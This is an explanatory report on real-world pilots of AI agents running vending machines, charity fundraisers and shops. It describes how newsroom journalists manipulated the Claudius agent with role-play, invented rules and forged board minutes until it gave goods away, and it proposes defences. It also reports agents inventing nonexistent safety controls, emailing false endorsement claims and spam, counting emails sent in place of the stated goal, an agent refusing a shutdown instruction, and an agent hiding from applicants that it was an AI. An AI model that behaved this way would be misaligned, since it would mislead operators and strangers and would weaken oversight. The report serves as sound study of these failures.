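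According to Andon Labs, nearly all the deception it found was agents inventing things to please customers, and it saw no agent lie to gain power. But some of these inventions could mislead an operator about safety. The invented Amazon script came with an invented human check, and the invented pricing team came with a two-person review. An operator who asked these agents what controls were in place would have heard about good ones that did not exist, so it is better to check the software and the bank statements.

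### The machine in the newsroom

Anthropic offered *The Wall Street Journal* a machine in mid-November 2025 because it wanted to test Claudius in a hostile setting that it did not control. Joanna Stern, a journalist there, agreed to look after the machine. Her account appeared in the newspaper that December, and the Greek newspaper To Vima republished it. *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025), a blog post that reproduces much of the article, adds the spending limits and some of the agents' messages.

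The machine was a cabinet with a large fridge and a touchscreen but no locks or sensors. Stern received the deliveries, filled the shelves, and recorded what was on them. The agent started with $1,000. The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Stern had to approve each purchase. The second ran on Sonnet 4.5, had Seymour Cash as its chief executive, and could place orders of up to $80 on its own.

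The first version was strict while only a handful of people could talk to it. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and turned down requests for cigarettes and underwear. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists.

Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, tried to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, standing in the basement of Moscow State University. After several hours and more than 140 messages, Claudius announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", an economic experiment in which everything would be free for two hours on Monday. Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, made the offer last longer by inventing a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He told Claudius that it was violating this rule and had to stop charging for goods, and Claudius set every price to zero.

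Around the same time, it ordered a PlayStation 5 after all, because someone had convinced it that the purchase was marketing. It also bought a live fish and several bottles of wine. All of these arrived, and the newsroom got them free. One morning Stern found a colleague searching the side of the machine for cash that Claudius claimed to have left her.

An approval gate should have stopped the PlayStation purchase, but a gate is only as strict as the person who operates it. Under the first version's rules, Stern must have approved the purchase, though her article attributes the decision to Claudius. She had agreed to the experiment because it sounded fun, and a PlayStation made a better story than a box of crisps. The Andon Labs employee who refused to buy the MacBooks, by contrast, was protecting their own company's money.

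Stern writes that Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red by the end of this phase. The newsroom then returned the PlayStation, which may be why the loss given in the article's headline is only "hundreds of dollars". Stern gives no closing balance. The experiment ended after three weeks, and Wilkins called it a disaster in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*. Logan Graham of Anthropic disagreed, and told Stern that the company could fix each failure.

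### A forged board meeting

The second version took over after a week. Seymour Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special orders again. Then Long came back with a PDF that appeared to show the shop was a public-benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit. Its stated purpose included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She also produced minutes of a board meeting, with people from the Slack channel as the directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's approval powers and temporarily stopped all sales for profit.

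At first, Claudius told Seymour Cash that the minutes looked fabricated and that this appeared to be a fraudulent attempt to take over the chief executive's authority. Seymour Cash told Claudius to accept nothing until Long got one of four named people to confirm that the meeting had happened. The two agents kept discussing the matter, but Seymour Cash eventually accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

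The agents had already detected the fraud, so a better fraud detector would not have helped. They abandoned that conclusion while talking to each other, much as Seymour Cash used to start out strict about Claudius's discounts in Anthropic's office and then agree with him. The check they chose was also weak, because any of the four people who could confirm the meeting might have said yes for fun. The four included Stern and someone called Rob, presumably the Rob Barry who had invented the compliance rule.

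On one of its own machines, Andon Labs saw an agent set up a board of directors with no forger involved, and make a trusted customer the chairman.

The new $80 limit was a reasonable way to keep the agent from buying another PlayStation, but it capped each order rather than total spending. With $1,000, an agent could place twelve $80 orders and have $40 left. This is a real risk because Andon Labs' founders have found that agents tend to spend whatever they have. Petersson recalled one that had about $1,600 and wanted five items at about $500 each. It bought three and was left with about $100. An operator can also cap weekly spending, but neither limit stops an agent from giving away goods it has already bought.

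Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius broke down because its context window filled up, which made it easier to lose track of its goals and rules. Graham added that the model had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude. The first explanation fits what Backlund had seen on earlier machines. He said agents usually resisted a trick that took only one or two messages, but whenever someone built up a story over ten or more, the agent ended up believing it. Barry's fake rule may have taken less effort than Long's Soviet history because the channel was already full of other people's arguments.

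The two versions also faced different tests. The second had a newer model and a boss, but it could spend without approval, and its customers had already practised on the first for a week. It also failed, but it may have been harder to fool. Long needed forged corporate documents to defeat it, and Graham thought earlier models would have done far worse.

### Four kinds of manipulation

Most of these tricks relied on friendly pressure, a false identity, forged authority, or a redefinition of the agent's goal. A defence against one can be useless against another. An identity check, for example, would not have stopped Long, because she was not pretending to be someone else.

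Friendly pressure includes flattery, sad stories and persistence. Ben presented his purchase of credit as a show of customer appreciation that would help the business grow. At Anthropic, according to Petersson, Claudius mostly rejected pleas about kidnapped grandmothers, but it gave a free bag of chips to someone who claimed to be poor and to have lost his food stamps. Operators can guard against this pressure by having checkout software, rather than the agent, make the final decision on price. The software could block any sale below cost, even one the agent had agreed to, apart from a goodwill allowance of perhaps $20 a week for all customers combined.

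A false identity works when the agent cannot check who is speaking, as with the copied Slack profile. The chat software records which account sent each message, so the scaffold can attach a label such as "customer" or "operator" that the sender cannot edit. The agent then no longer has to judge whether the sender is who they claim to be.

Someone can forge authority under their own name, as Barry and Long did, by claiming that a rule or a board requires the agent to obey. Seymour Cash was right to seek confirmation but sought it from the customers. Changes to an agent's powers should reach it only through a channel customers cannot write to, such as a settings page only the operator can open. The agent can then treat any document in the chat as a customer's claim, however official it looks, and check with the operator if it might be genuine.

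Vendo, the agent that *Fortune*'s journalists tested in 2026, did better against a forgery. Lichtenberg reports that an editor had Claude write a letter on a hotel's letterhead. The letter mentioned senior *Fortune* staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo refused, which is encouraging, but the journalists had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, so it may have rejected the goods without recognizing the forgery. A more informative test would use a forged letter to ask for something ordinary, such as 200 free bottles of water. Vendo also refused when a staff member told it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. Petersson found the second refusal a little worrying, but an agent that shut down whenever a customer told it to would be very easy to sabotage.

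When people redefine the goal, the agent can keep acting as if it is doing its job. People can present a PlayStation as marketing, and free snacks as an economic experiment or the mission of a public-benefit corporation. The trust scores on the Happy Hour machine worked similarly, by giving the agent a new number to maximise. This kind of manipulation is the hardest to defend against, because real shops do spend money on marketing and hand out free samples. An operator can't sensibly ban every giveaway, but can decide in advance how much they may cost. With a marketing budget of $50 a month, the agent couldn't buy a PlayStation even if it were completely wrong about what counts as marketing.

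A second opinion could also help if it came from outside the conversation. Petersson has noticed that a model usually identifies an act as wrong or illegal when asked directly, but may still do it when tricked. An operator could therefore ask a fresh copy of the model about a proposed action, such as "set all prices to zero", showing it only the action and the shop's accounts, not the customer's reasons. Seymour Cash, by contrast, spent hours hearing the reasons from Claudius. None of these pilots compared the two arrangements, and a fresh copy would still share the first one's blind spots.

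Long combined methods in her second attempt, using the forged minutes for authority and the company's supposed mission as a new goal for the agent. An operator is unlikely to foresee that story or the one about Moscow State University, but both ended with the agent setting its prices to zero, which a minimum price in the checkout software would have prevented. Strict limits also block sensible decisions, such as selling yesterday's sandwiches below cost, but a small shop is better off wasting some sandwiches than having to recognise every possible lie.

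### Pranksters and ordinary customers

People usually tried to trick each of Andon Labs' agents several times a day. The company thinks this free safety testing is worth the loss of realism, but its founders disagree about how much realism is lost. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the machines at AI companies were probably less realistic than the simulation, where nobody was deliberately hostile. Backlund doubted this because he expected people to mess with any agent they could chat with. Petersson then limited his claim to a machine whose customers did not know that a language model ran it.

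Both could be right, since they had different machines in mind. A customer who can only choose a drink and tap a card can't argue, but once a machine takes requests by message, somebody will ask for a discount. The founders told Latent Space that they had looked for space inside a company for the first machine partly because people would probably vandalise one in public.

Few ordinary customers would make as much effort as Long did. Her first attempt took 140 messages, or well over two hours at a minute per message, and won some free snacks that she shared with the newsroom. But an attacker can have a language model write the messages, as the *Fortune* editor did with the hotel's letter. The reward also grows with the agent's budget, and someone who could actually spend $49,000 of credit would have good reason to send that many messages.

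In other respects pranksters are easier to deal with than thieves. They show off in a shared channel, where the operator can see the trick and fix the weakness the same day. The journalists also returned the PlayStation. A thief would keep quiet, ask for something plausible, and do it again next week. Someone relying on results from an office of pranksters could therefore overestimate how often people attack an agent and underestimate how much a successful attack costs.

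An operator's losses depend as much on the number of attacks as on how easily the agent is fooled. Suppose half of all attempts succeed and each success costs the shop $40. A newsroom that makes 50 attempts a week would cost it $1,000 a week. In a quiet office with one attempt every two weeks, the same agent would lose an average of $10 a week. Neither Andon Labs nor the *Journal* published a success rate, so their results show that certain attacks can work but not how often they do. Petersson had the impression that Grok, xAI's model, was harder to trick than Claude, but when asked whether he had a number for this, he said it was only a qualitative observation.

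Anthropic similarly found that Claudius, the agent running its own shop, had become much better at doing business with people who acted in good faith, but its eagerness to please still made it an easy target for the others. A machine whose customers don't know that an AI runs it, like the one Petersson imagined, would give a better estimate of what honest customers cost, but it would also make them part of an experiment without their knowledge.

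## Groups of agents raising money for charity

Agents in the AI Village had to find people and ask them for money, whereas the agents in the shops mostly waited for customers to message them. AI Digest, a project of the American non-profit Sage, explains what AI systems can do. It launched the Village in April 2025 with four agents and told them to raise as much as they could for charity. A year later it repeated the exercise with newer models, which raised about a quarter as much.

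### How the Village works

The idea for the AI Village came from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming what they did. *How the AI Village works*, by the Village's co-creator Adam Binksmith, describes a loop much like the one behind Claudius, except that the model also receives a screenshot of its own computer and can click, type or message the other agents. Every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to choose what to record in its notes, and the agent then starts afresh with only those notes.

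The agents share a group chat, and anyone can watch the chat and the computer screens on the Village's website. From April to August 2025, viewers could also write in the chat.

The agents asked for money but never held any, so the fundraisers couldn't show how an agent would handle a bank balance. Donors paid through fundraising websites, which passed the money to the charities. Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* mentions giving the agents money only as something to try later. The main risks were to the charities' reputations, donors' trust and the time of strangers whom the agents contacted. For example, a notice on the JustGiving page *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* warns that the charity has neither consented to the appeal nor reviewed the text. If the agent had described the charity's work wrongly, donors might have blamed the charity.

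### The first fundraiser, April and May 2025

The agents began by researching charities, and one agent made a spreadsheet to compare them. They chose Helen Keller International, which gives vitamin A supplements to children, and raised $300 in the first week. Later they added a second fundraising page, for the Malaria Consortium, because supporters in the European Union could not donate through the first. The agents' closing appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, lists $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from nine for the Malaria Consortium. The total of $1,984 was 28% of their $7,000 goal.

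The campaign lasted a little over five weeks, with about 60 hours of running time. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* gives the length as 30 days at about two hours a day, but also describes something that happened on Day 35. The 30 days are probably days on which the agents ran, while the Village's day numbers include weekends. Christmas Day 2025 is Day 268 in the agents' logs, which makes 2 April Day 1 and 9 May, the date of the closing appeal, Day 38. Binksmith says the Village runs only on weekdays, and that period contains 28 of them.

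Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the first donation page, opened a Twitter account that gained hundreds of followers, held a public question-and-answer session and sent a press release. It also posted on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried many of the same things and mostly failed.

OpenAI's GPT-4o kept pausing itself, once for 12 hours, and nobody worked out why. The organisers replaced it with GPT-4.1, which wrote incorrect reports about what the other agents were doing. They eventually asked GPT-4.1 to pause. Another OpenAI model, o3, made images for the campaign, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found a way to share image files after the others had repeatedly failed. All of the agents spent so much time on documents and progress trackers that the organisers had to urge them to do something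 else.

Viewers sometimes helped, for instance by suggesting a profile picture for the Twitter account, but they also led the agents off task. They got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make arcade games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to watch cat videos, and Gemini to teach maths in Spanish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also spent a while looking for a connection between effective altruism (EA) and the video game company EA Sports. After someone inspired the agents to try to create a page on OnlyFans, a site best known for sexual content, the organisers introduced chat moderation earlier than planned.

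The Village's visitors apparently only had to ask the agents for their time, whereas Katherine Long had needed more than 140 messages to talk Claudius into giving away snacks. The visitors' requests didn't look like attacks, and an agent with an open-ended goal and a chat full of friendly people had no obvious reason to refuse them. A price floor or a spending limit would not have helped, because the agents were giving away their time.

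Anti-bot measures on some websites hindered the agents. OpenAI's o1 was supposed to promote the campaign on Reddit, and began by posting comments to earn enough standing to start its own discussions. Reddit suspended the account for being a bot before o1 could start any. The Claude agents refused to tick boxes labelled "I am not a robot".

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also decided to thank the donors by email, because thanking people makes them more likely to give again. It wrote the message and made up an address to send it to. When the email failed, the agent treated this as a technical fault until a human told it the address wasn't real. This did no harm, but an agent that emails people without considering whether it can or should is more of a problem once it can find real addresses.

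### Unsolicited emails

By autumn 2025 the Village had more agents and a new goal every week or so. Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists to promote a daily puzzle game and a tool that checked people's eligibility for benefits. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most of the emails contained false claims. The anti-poverty charity Heifer International had turned the tool down, but the agents told other charities that Heifer had endorsed it. One email described the tool as validated by Heifer and "deploying globally".

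The false claim grew partly because the agents trusted each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Claude Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection from Heifer and understood it correctly, but it recorded both the rejection and the supposed validation in its notes, then repeated the validation in its emails. Tekofsky found no sign in the agents' written reasoning that they intended to lie, but the emails would still have misled a charity that read them. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

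That protection was gone by Christmas. On 22 December Binksmith asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, and told them an act would count only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it. The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to well-known programmers, scientists and teachers. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a summary written by a language model, gives Claude Haiku's own count as 157 acts by Christmas Day. Claude Opus 4.5 found that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, where programmers share their work, reveals the author's email address even if their profile hides it.

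The agents carefully checked that each email had gone out by waiting for Gmail's confirmation and then looking in the Sent folder. They took much less care to find out whether anyone was pleased. GPT-5.2 even put "no reply needed" in the subject line of an email to an educational non-profit. This is polite between people, but it gave up the confirmation that the goal required. By then the agents were counting emails sent, which was much easier to increase than the number of grateful recipients.

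One of the recipients was Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and UTF-8, the web's standard text encoding. Pike posted that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reconstructed the event from the Village's public logs. Opus found Pike's address at 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, wrote six paragraphs about his career, and sent them about six minutes later. It then logged the third act of the day as complete and began choosing a recipient for the fourth.

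Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied "Stop." to the thank-you email Opus sent him. The software developer Dan Abramov asked Opus to tell the whole Village that spamming people is not a kindness. According to the timestamps in AI Digest's summary, Opus read Abramov's complaint half an hour before it wrote to Pike, which would make the email to Pike much worse. But those timestamps are doubtful, because the entry with Abramov's complaint also lists van Rossum's reply, at 18:10, and the logs show that Opus didn't write to van Rossum until 18:28.

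Willison argued that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the real fault was letting them email strangers without human review. Binksmith replied that agents need email for people to see how well they do real tasks, such as organising an event, and that these emails had probably wasted very little time. But he conceded that he should have changed the instructions when the agents were writing to charities in the autumn.

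Binksmith is probably right about the minutes lost, but Willison's criticism is stronger because a review would have been quick. At a minute per email, one person could have read 157 drafts in under three hours, and would have noticed after the first few that nobody had asked for them. Binksmith's request for "as many" acts as possible had also encouraged the agents to choose whatever they could do fastest.

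### How the rules changed

On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. They stopped emailing strangers and began preparing contributions to other people's software projects instead. Within 40 minutes he had banned unrequested comments and code proposals on GitHub as well. The agents spent the rest of the day writing a guide to kindness based on consent and building a web form where people could ask for help, but they didn't get approval to launch the form.

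These bans were instructions that the agents could have broken. Willison at first thought the organisers should take away the email accounts, then realised that an agent with a web browser could sign up for a free one elsewhere. Enforcing the ban in software would have meant restricting which sites the agents could reach, which would also have limited the real-world tasks they could attempt.

The Village later began requiring agents to get approval before contacting a person or posting on a website meant for people. An agent must submit the recipient and the text, and the organisers approve the request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith says they introduced this test because agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it at all. Backlund had also put outgoing email first when asked where Andon Labs' shop agents most needed a human check.

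Agents do not need approval to reply to people who write to them, or to contact AI agents outside the Village. The second exception made sense because the approval rule was meant to protect people from spam, but it made it easy for agents in the next fundraiser to appear active by messaging other AI agents.

### The second fundraiser, 2026

For the Village's first anniversary, in April 2026, the agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders (MSF). The organisers aimed for about as many hours as the year before. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did most of the campaigning, and two more models joined near the end. Viewers could no longer write in the chat.

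The agents were clearly more capable in 2026 than in 2025, when a Claude model struggled to set up a donation page. They made a 29-page campaign website, two videos, a trivia game and a memory game. AI Digest reports that they raised $510 from 17 donors. Their donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, shows $505 raised toward a $5,000 goal. The agents also pointed people to the charity's own donation site, which may account for the other $5.

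Until 14 April the agents believed they had beaten the previous year's total, which they thought was $232 because one of them had seen that figure on another agent's page. The organisers then told them the true total was $1,984, and the agent gemini-3-1-pro promptly published a correction, *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*. For about the first two weeks, the agents had measured themselves against a target that was about an eighth of the real total. Thinking they were ahead gave them little reason to ask whether their methods worked. They could have found the right number by looking at the two donation pages from 2025.

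Much of the agents' promotion reached nobody with money. Claude Opus, for example, joined ClawPrint, a small blogging site for AI agents with 37 writers and 3,366 posts. Opus wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments, or more than 55 for every post (Tekofsky, 2026, *More capable AI, less money raised*).

The agents had spent the previous week talking to agents outside the Village and kept doing so. The approval rule probably encouraged this. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, gemini-3-1-pro reports that its team was still waiting for permission to post in several places and had meanwhile been "heavily active" on sites for agents. A bug in the new approval tool had also lost every request from its first day. But the agents were also free to post on Twitter and on DEV.to, a site for programmers, so the rule doesn't fully explain why they spent so much effort on other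 AIs.

Christine Kozobarich, a writer who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes another distraction in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The agents worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI, so they built elaborate ways for donors to check where the money went. The concern was reasonable, but the agents put more effort into building and advertising these checks than into reaching possible donors. Kozobarich accepts that the rules made outreach harder, but thinks the agents still misjudged what was holding donations back. An established website ran the donation page and the money went straight to a famous charity, which already addressed most of donors' worries about trust.

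The agents still got some human help even though the chat was closed. A supporter with the username Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could create a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. The supporter also objected that the campaign's thank-you letter generator felt a bit like lying, since the letters didn't come from the agents and weren't personal. The agents fixed this and several other faults the supporter found.

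### Why the newer agents raised less

Tekofsky thinks the main reason is that fewer people were excited to follow along, and viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025. With the chat closed, people could no longer talk to the agents or help them when they got stuck. An AI-run fundraiser was also less novel by 2026, when many people were using agents at work. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs.

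All of these explanations are plausible, but two campaigns can't show how much each one mattered, because the models, the chat, the outreach rules, the charity and the public's familiarity with agents all changed between them. Tekofsky calls the Village a field experiment rather than a lab experiment and compares it to anthropology. Even a careful repeat could not recreate the novelty of the first fundraiser run by AI agents.

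The size of the gifts is a small clue to why donations fell. If nobody gave through both pages in 2025, there were 26 donors, who gave an average of $76. In 2026 there were 17, who gave an average of $30. Had those 17 given $76 each, the total would have been about $1,300, so smaller gifts explain more of the fall than the loss of donors does. Promotion aimed at other agents should mainly reduce the number of donors, and it is less clear why it would make the remaining donors give less. A loss of excitement could do both. But the averages deserve little weight because there were so few donors. A single gift of $500 would have nearly doubled the 2026 total.

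To find out whether newer models are better fundraisers, AI Digest would have to run old and new models at the same time, with the same charity, rules and access to the public, and keep them from sharing an audience. It would also need many more than two teams. That would be expensive and would mean sending many more unsolicited appeals.

### What the donations measure

Most of the messages donors left on the 2026 page were about the agents. One donor called them precious and told them to enjoy the process. Another wrote, "Anything that thinks is my brother." A third called them trailblazers but also praised the charity. One gift came jointly from a person and the Claude agent they worked with, who had met the Village's agents online. Donors who leave messages may not be typical, but the messages fit the organisers' view that most of the money in 2025 came from people watching the agents.

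If donors are paying for the show, the total reflects the audience's interest more than the agents' skill, which would explain how better agents could raise less. Judging agents by the total could also reward the wrong things, because an agent that struggles to press a button or stops mid-task may be more entertaining than one that writes a good appeal. An agent judged only on money raised would also do better by exaggerating what a charity achieves, much as the Village's agents exaggerated what Heifer thought of their tool.

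The total also doesn't account for what donors would have given anyway. Suppose someone gives Doctors Without Borders $100 every year, and this year gives $50 of it through the agents' page. The page records $50, but the charity has gained nothing. Every fundraiser has this problem, but it may have been worse in 2025, when the agents appealed to effective altruists, many of whom already give to similar charities.

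The donations also can't be compared simply with the cost of the Village. Binksmith put its running costs in June 2026 at roughly $10,000 a month, about 20 times what the second fundraiser raised. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking mocks the $1,984 from the first year as a modest return on the cost of building and running such models. This is unfair to the Village, because its purpose is to show people how agents behave and the money was a by-product, but a charity thinking of copying it should take the comparison more seriously.

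Such a charity could learn more by sending a random half of its mailing list an appeal written by an agent and the other half one written by its staff, then comparing gifts, complaints and unsubscribes. Staff would have to check the agent's claims before sending its appeal. If the charity told subscribers that an AI had written the appeal, some of the difference would reflect their feelings about AI rather than the quality of the writing, but the charity would need to know about those feelings too.

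## A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses and gave the AI agents running them budgets, premises and human staff. Luna runs Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow, and Mona runs Andon Café in Stockholm. Backlund told Observer he was quite sure AI would become capable of managing people. The founders wanted to find out what Luna could already handle and use that to improve their tests of AI models.

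### What Luna could do

The founders signed a three-year lease on the shop for a reported $7,500 a month. They gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and works through email, a phone line, the card and the shop's security cameras, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. The shop sells books, candles, prints, games and its own merchandise.

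Petersson told NBC News that Luna had "full financial autonomy" under a cap of about $100,000. The agent in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom could spend only $80 on an order without asking. Luna haggled with suppliers, ordered the stock and bought an internet connection from AT&T. It scheduled AT&T's visit before asking Leah Stamm, the Andon Labs employee helping it set up, whether she could be there at 8 a.m. the next day.

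A reporter from the news site SFGate had a different impression, writing in September that Luna needed people to rubber-stamp any decision it made. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the article at length. Both descriptions can be partly right, since Luna ordered stock and signed up for services by itself, but people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out its one decision to dismiss somebody.

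The staff greet customers, fill the shelves and make the place "feel, well, human", according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). They also use their own judgement about Luna's requests. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the shop and an AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room because that would leave the shop unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a stray coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" because it is flexible when people need time off.

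Luna handles sales itself, even when a clerk is standing at the counter. The SFGate reporter had to buy a can of Olipop soda by telephone, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The sale went through after he explained. A clerk could have done it faster, so in this case the agent made the shop worse for the customer.

### Hiring people without telling them

Stan reports that Luna did not tell job applicants it was an AI. This matters more than a customer not knowing who chose the candles, because applicants hand over personal details and may give up another job. They would reasonably want to know that their prospective boss is a language model with an unreliable memory.

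Mona, by contrast, said in the first line of its LinkedIn job advertisement that an AI was doing the hiring. About 30 people applied, some with doctorates, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Mona passed over the applicants with doctorates and interviewed Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years. He dressed up for the video call, though Mona took part by voice only, and he got the job as barista.

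The two job markets are too different to compare numerically, but Mona's advertisement shows that an agent can disclose that it is an AI and still find a suitable person. Andon Labs could add a fixed disclosure sentence to every job advertisement and first email, so that disclosure doesn't depend on the agent's prediction of what will attract candidates.

Luna has also said false things when it had nothing obvious to gain. In a telephone interview with NBC, it explained why a particular brand of tea suited the shop, which doesn't sell tea. Within minutes it emailed a correction, writing that it struggled with "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure", as Moneywise reports. This is a better response than Backlund got from the vending agent that kept defending its imaginary Amazon script. But an emailed correction does less good in a job interview, because the applicant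 may accept an offer before it arrives.

After hiring staff, Luna lost track of the rota, and one day nobody was there to run the shop. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, a local television report from the first two weeks, mentions scheduling problems and large unnecessary orders. In April, the San Francisco news site SFist ran a headline saying Luna was paying female employees less. In a shop with about three employees, such a gap could easily come from differences in experience or hours. But a company has to be able to explain the gap, and an agent that forgets its own decisions may not be able to say how it set pay.

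### The first dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person.

Before it hired anyone, Luna had written a handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness to dismissal. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. On one shift when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but it never dismissed the employee as the handbook required, because the handbook was no longer in its memory.

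Luna had not always neglected the handbook. Moneywise reports that it once saw an employee on the security cameras using a phone during a quiet period, and tightened the rules on phones in response. Luna could react at once to what it saw on camera, but to notice a pattern across 23 shifts it had to keep a record and go back to it, and nothing in the shop prompted it to do that. Andon Labs considers this typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are bad at retaining knowledge and acting unprompted.

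The employee had also tested how much they could get away with. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that they asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time, the employee announced a trip to another store while nobody else was on duty. Luna wrote "STOP", but the employee went. Seymour Cash had the same difficulty in Anthropic's office, where a chat message could not stop a payment that Claudius had already begun. Luna could have prevented the snack purchase if it had been able to block the card.

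An Andon Labs staff member eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules, then assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning. When the staff member told it that the employee had already received warnings, Luna recommended dismissal, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna also recommended that a person break the news in a conversation.

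Luna had a good reason to change its recommendation from a warning to dismissal when it learned that the employee had already been warned, because the right step under the handbook depended on that. The change may still look like Luna giving the answer its operator wanted, and Barmann thinks that the people behind the shop more or less led Luna to the decision. Luna didn't remember giving the earlier warning, so a person had to tell it, and it couldn't have known if that person was misinforming it.

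Andon Labs could separate the two explanations with a small experiment. It could give fresh copies of the model the full attendance record with a neutral question, such as what the handbook requires, and count how many recommend dismissal. It could then give other copies a punctual employee's record and ask, in the same pointed way, whether this person was still a good fit. If many of those copies also recommended dismissal, the prompting would explain most of the result. Luna's case alone can't settle this, and Andon Labs itself stresses that it was a single event in which Luna needed a nudge.

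Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner, and that the case didn't show an AI being more ruthless. He has also warned that companies are increasingly training models to be ruthless in pursuing goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. That warning is about later models, and Luna's patience is weak evidence of how one of them would behave in the same job. Reports also differ on which model Luna was, with Stan naming Claude Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed naming Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have switched models during the spring and summer, or one of the reports may be wrong.

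Patience with this employee did not clearly help customers or coworkers, either. Customers found the shop closed for hours, and a colleague told Pirate Wires that the employee had been unreliable and strange to work with. The same colleague called the job the easiest he had ever had and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". His main worry was that the shop wasn't making money.

Luna was much faster at finding a replacement. It recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may not have been qualified. Luna had just lost an employee over 17 late arrivals and should have noticed the missed interview, but by then its immediate task was to fill the vacancy.

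### The shop's losses

Luna expected to make a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU that this was unlikely, and they were right. After 13 days, Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing, but revenue grows at almost any new shop, whether or not it is profitable. Around May, Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reported that Luna had spent about $13,000 on running the shop. In mid-August, Bernama (2026), the Malaysian news agency, reported that the shop had made sales but no profit.

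When SFGate's reporter visited in September, screens on the wall showed that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left. He was the only customer, though it was a sunny weekday afternoon and the street had plenty of passers-by. On the day of the *IEEE Spectrum* interview, two people came in during the clerk's first hour. They took free pins and stickers but bought nothing.

SFGate also reported that revenue was far below the cost of the AI's tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies charge for each one a model reads or writes. A shop agent reads a great many because the scaffold resends the agent's instructions and recent history at every step. Luna uses tokens even to sell a can of soda, which a clerk could ring up at no extra cost.

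The true loss is probably well above $40,000. The balance fell by about $8,000 a month from April to September, and the reported rent would account for nearly all of that. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, who together would cost more than $6,000 a month even at San Francisco's minimum wage. Rent and wages would have come to roughly $70,000 over five months, before buying any stock. Sales were too low to make up the difference, so the screens must leave out some of these costs, which Andon Labs presumably pays from elsewhere.

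This makes the balance a poor measure of how well Luna is doing. An operator would have to charge the shop for rent, wages and tokens to know whether it could support itself, but could leave out the rent when checking only whether Luna overspends, since Luna didn't choose it. Visitors naturally read the single number on the screens as the answer to both questions.

SFGate's reporter concluded that nobody had set up the experiment to give proper results. It is a weak test of whether AI can run a shop, because there is only one shop and no comparable one with a human manager. A human with the same $100,000 might also have failed to sell art-museum gifts on that street. The experiment has been more useful for finding particular faults, such as the forgotten handbook, because these are recognisable without a second shop for comparison.

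### Letting others try

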